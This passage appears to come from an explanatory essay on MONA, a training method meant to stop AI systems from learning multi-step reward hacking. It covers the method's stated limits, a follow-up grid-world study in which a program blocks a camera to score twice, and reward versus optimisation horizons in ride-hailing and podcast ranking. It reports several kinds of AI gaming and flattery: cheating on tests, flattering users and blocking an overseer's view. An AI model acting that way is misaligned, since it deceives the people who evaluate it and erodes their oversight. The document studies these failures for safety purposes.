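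This is good evidence that the horizon caused the cheating, because the rewards were identical. But the task had only two steps, and the researchers designed it so that cheating would be possible. They are also clear about the method's limits:

- MONA may reduce performance. A system won't learn harmful strategies that its overseer can't understand, but it won't learn excellent ones either, and AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to reach this way.
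- It does not prevent cheating within one step. The model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An assistant that flatters its user in a single reply is another example, so MONA would not have solved the problem with GPT-4o.
- Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate.

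The ban on using outcomes conflicts with the hindsight training described earlier, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. This training can reward a system for any later event that impresses the evaluator, including one the system caused. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating returned when they based approval on simulated outcomes. They prefer to keep approval based on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways.

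The practical difficulty is getting good approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied this in a small grid world from the original paper, where a program is meant to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the published results, ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the ideal approval with predictions learned from examples. In the best run, the program never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

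That comparison puts learned approval at a disadvantage, because Heath's run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, since a program that usually fails at the task may not have learned how to cheat either. The learned approval also relied partly on a model trained to recognise cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

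### Two horizons

"Short-sighted" may refer to either of two horizons. The *reward horizon* is how much of the future each score covers. The *optimisation horizon* is how many later scores the optimiser counts when it chooses an action.

| | Optimiser counts only the next score | Optimiser also counts later scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Score covers the immediate result** | Ranking trips by fare | Maximising fares over a shift, or engagement over months |
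| **Score includes a forecast** | DiDi's value-adjusted weights, Spotify's podcast ranking, MONA | Adding a bonus for every drop-off in the centre |

Ranking by fare fails because both horizons are short, so the system doesn't represent the empty suburb. Lengthening either horizon can correct this, but lengthening both can count the same benefit twice, as the bonus for the centre did, unless the designer subtracts the forecast when the driver leaves.

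Myopia works as a safeguard in MONA because the system optimises only over a short horizon, with a reward that includes the overseer's forecast of long-run effects. The system can still act for the long run, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. This restriction would usually limit a dispatcher needlessly when later rewards depend on a car's location, because the platform wants the dispatcher to use any real pattern in demand, including those nobody has noticed. The restriction makes more sense when some ways of raising later rewards are unacceptable, such as changing users' tastes or weakening a test.

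A short optimisation horizon gives much less protection against a system changing users' tastes if the system forecasts later behaviour from past outcomes. Spotify's ranking optimises only the current recommendation, but it uses a prediction of later listening based on what earlier listeners went on to do. If a show kept people listening by changing their tastes, that listening would raise the show's predicted value, and the system would recommend it more often.
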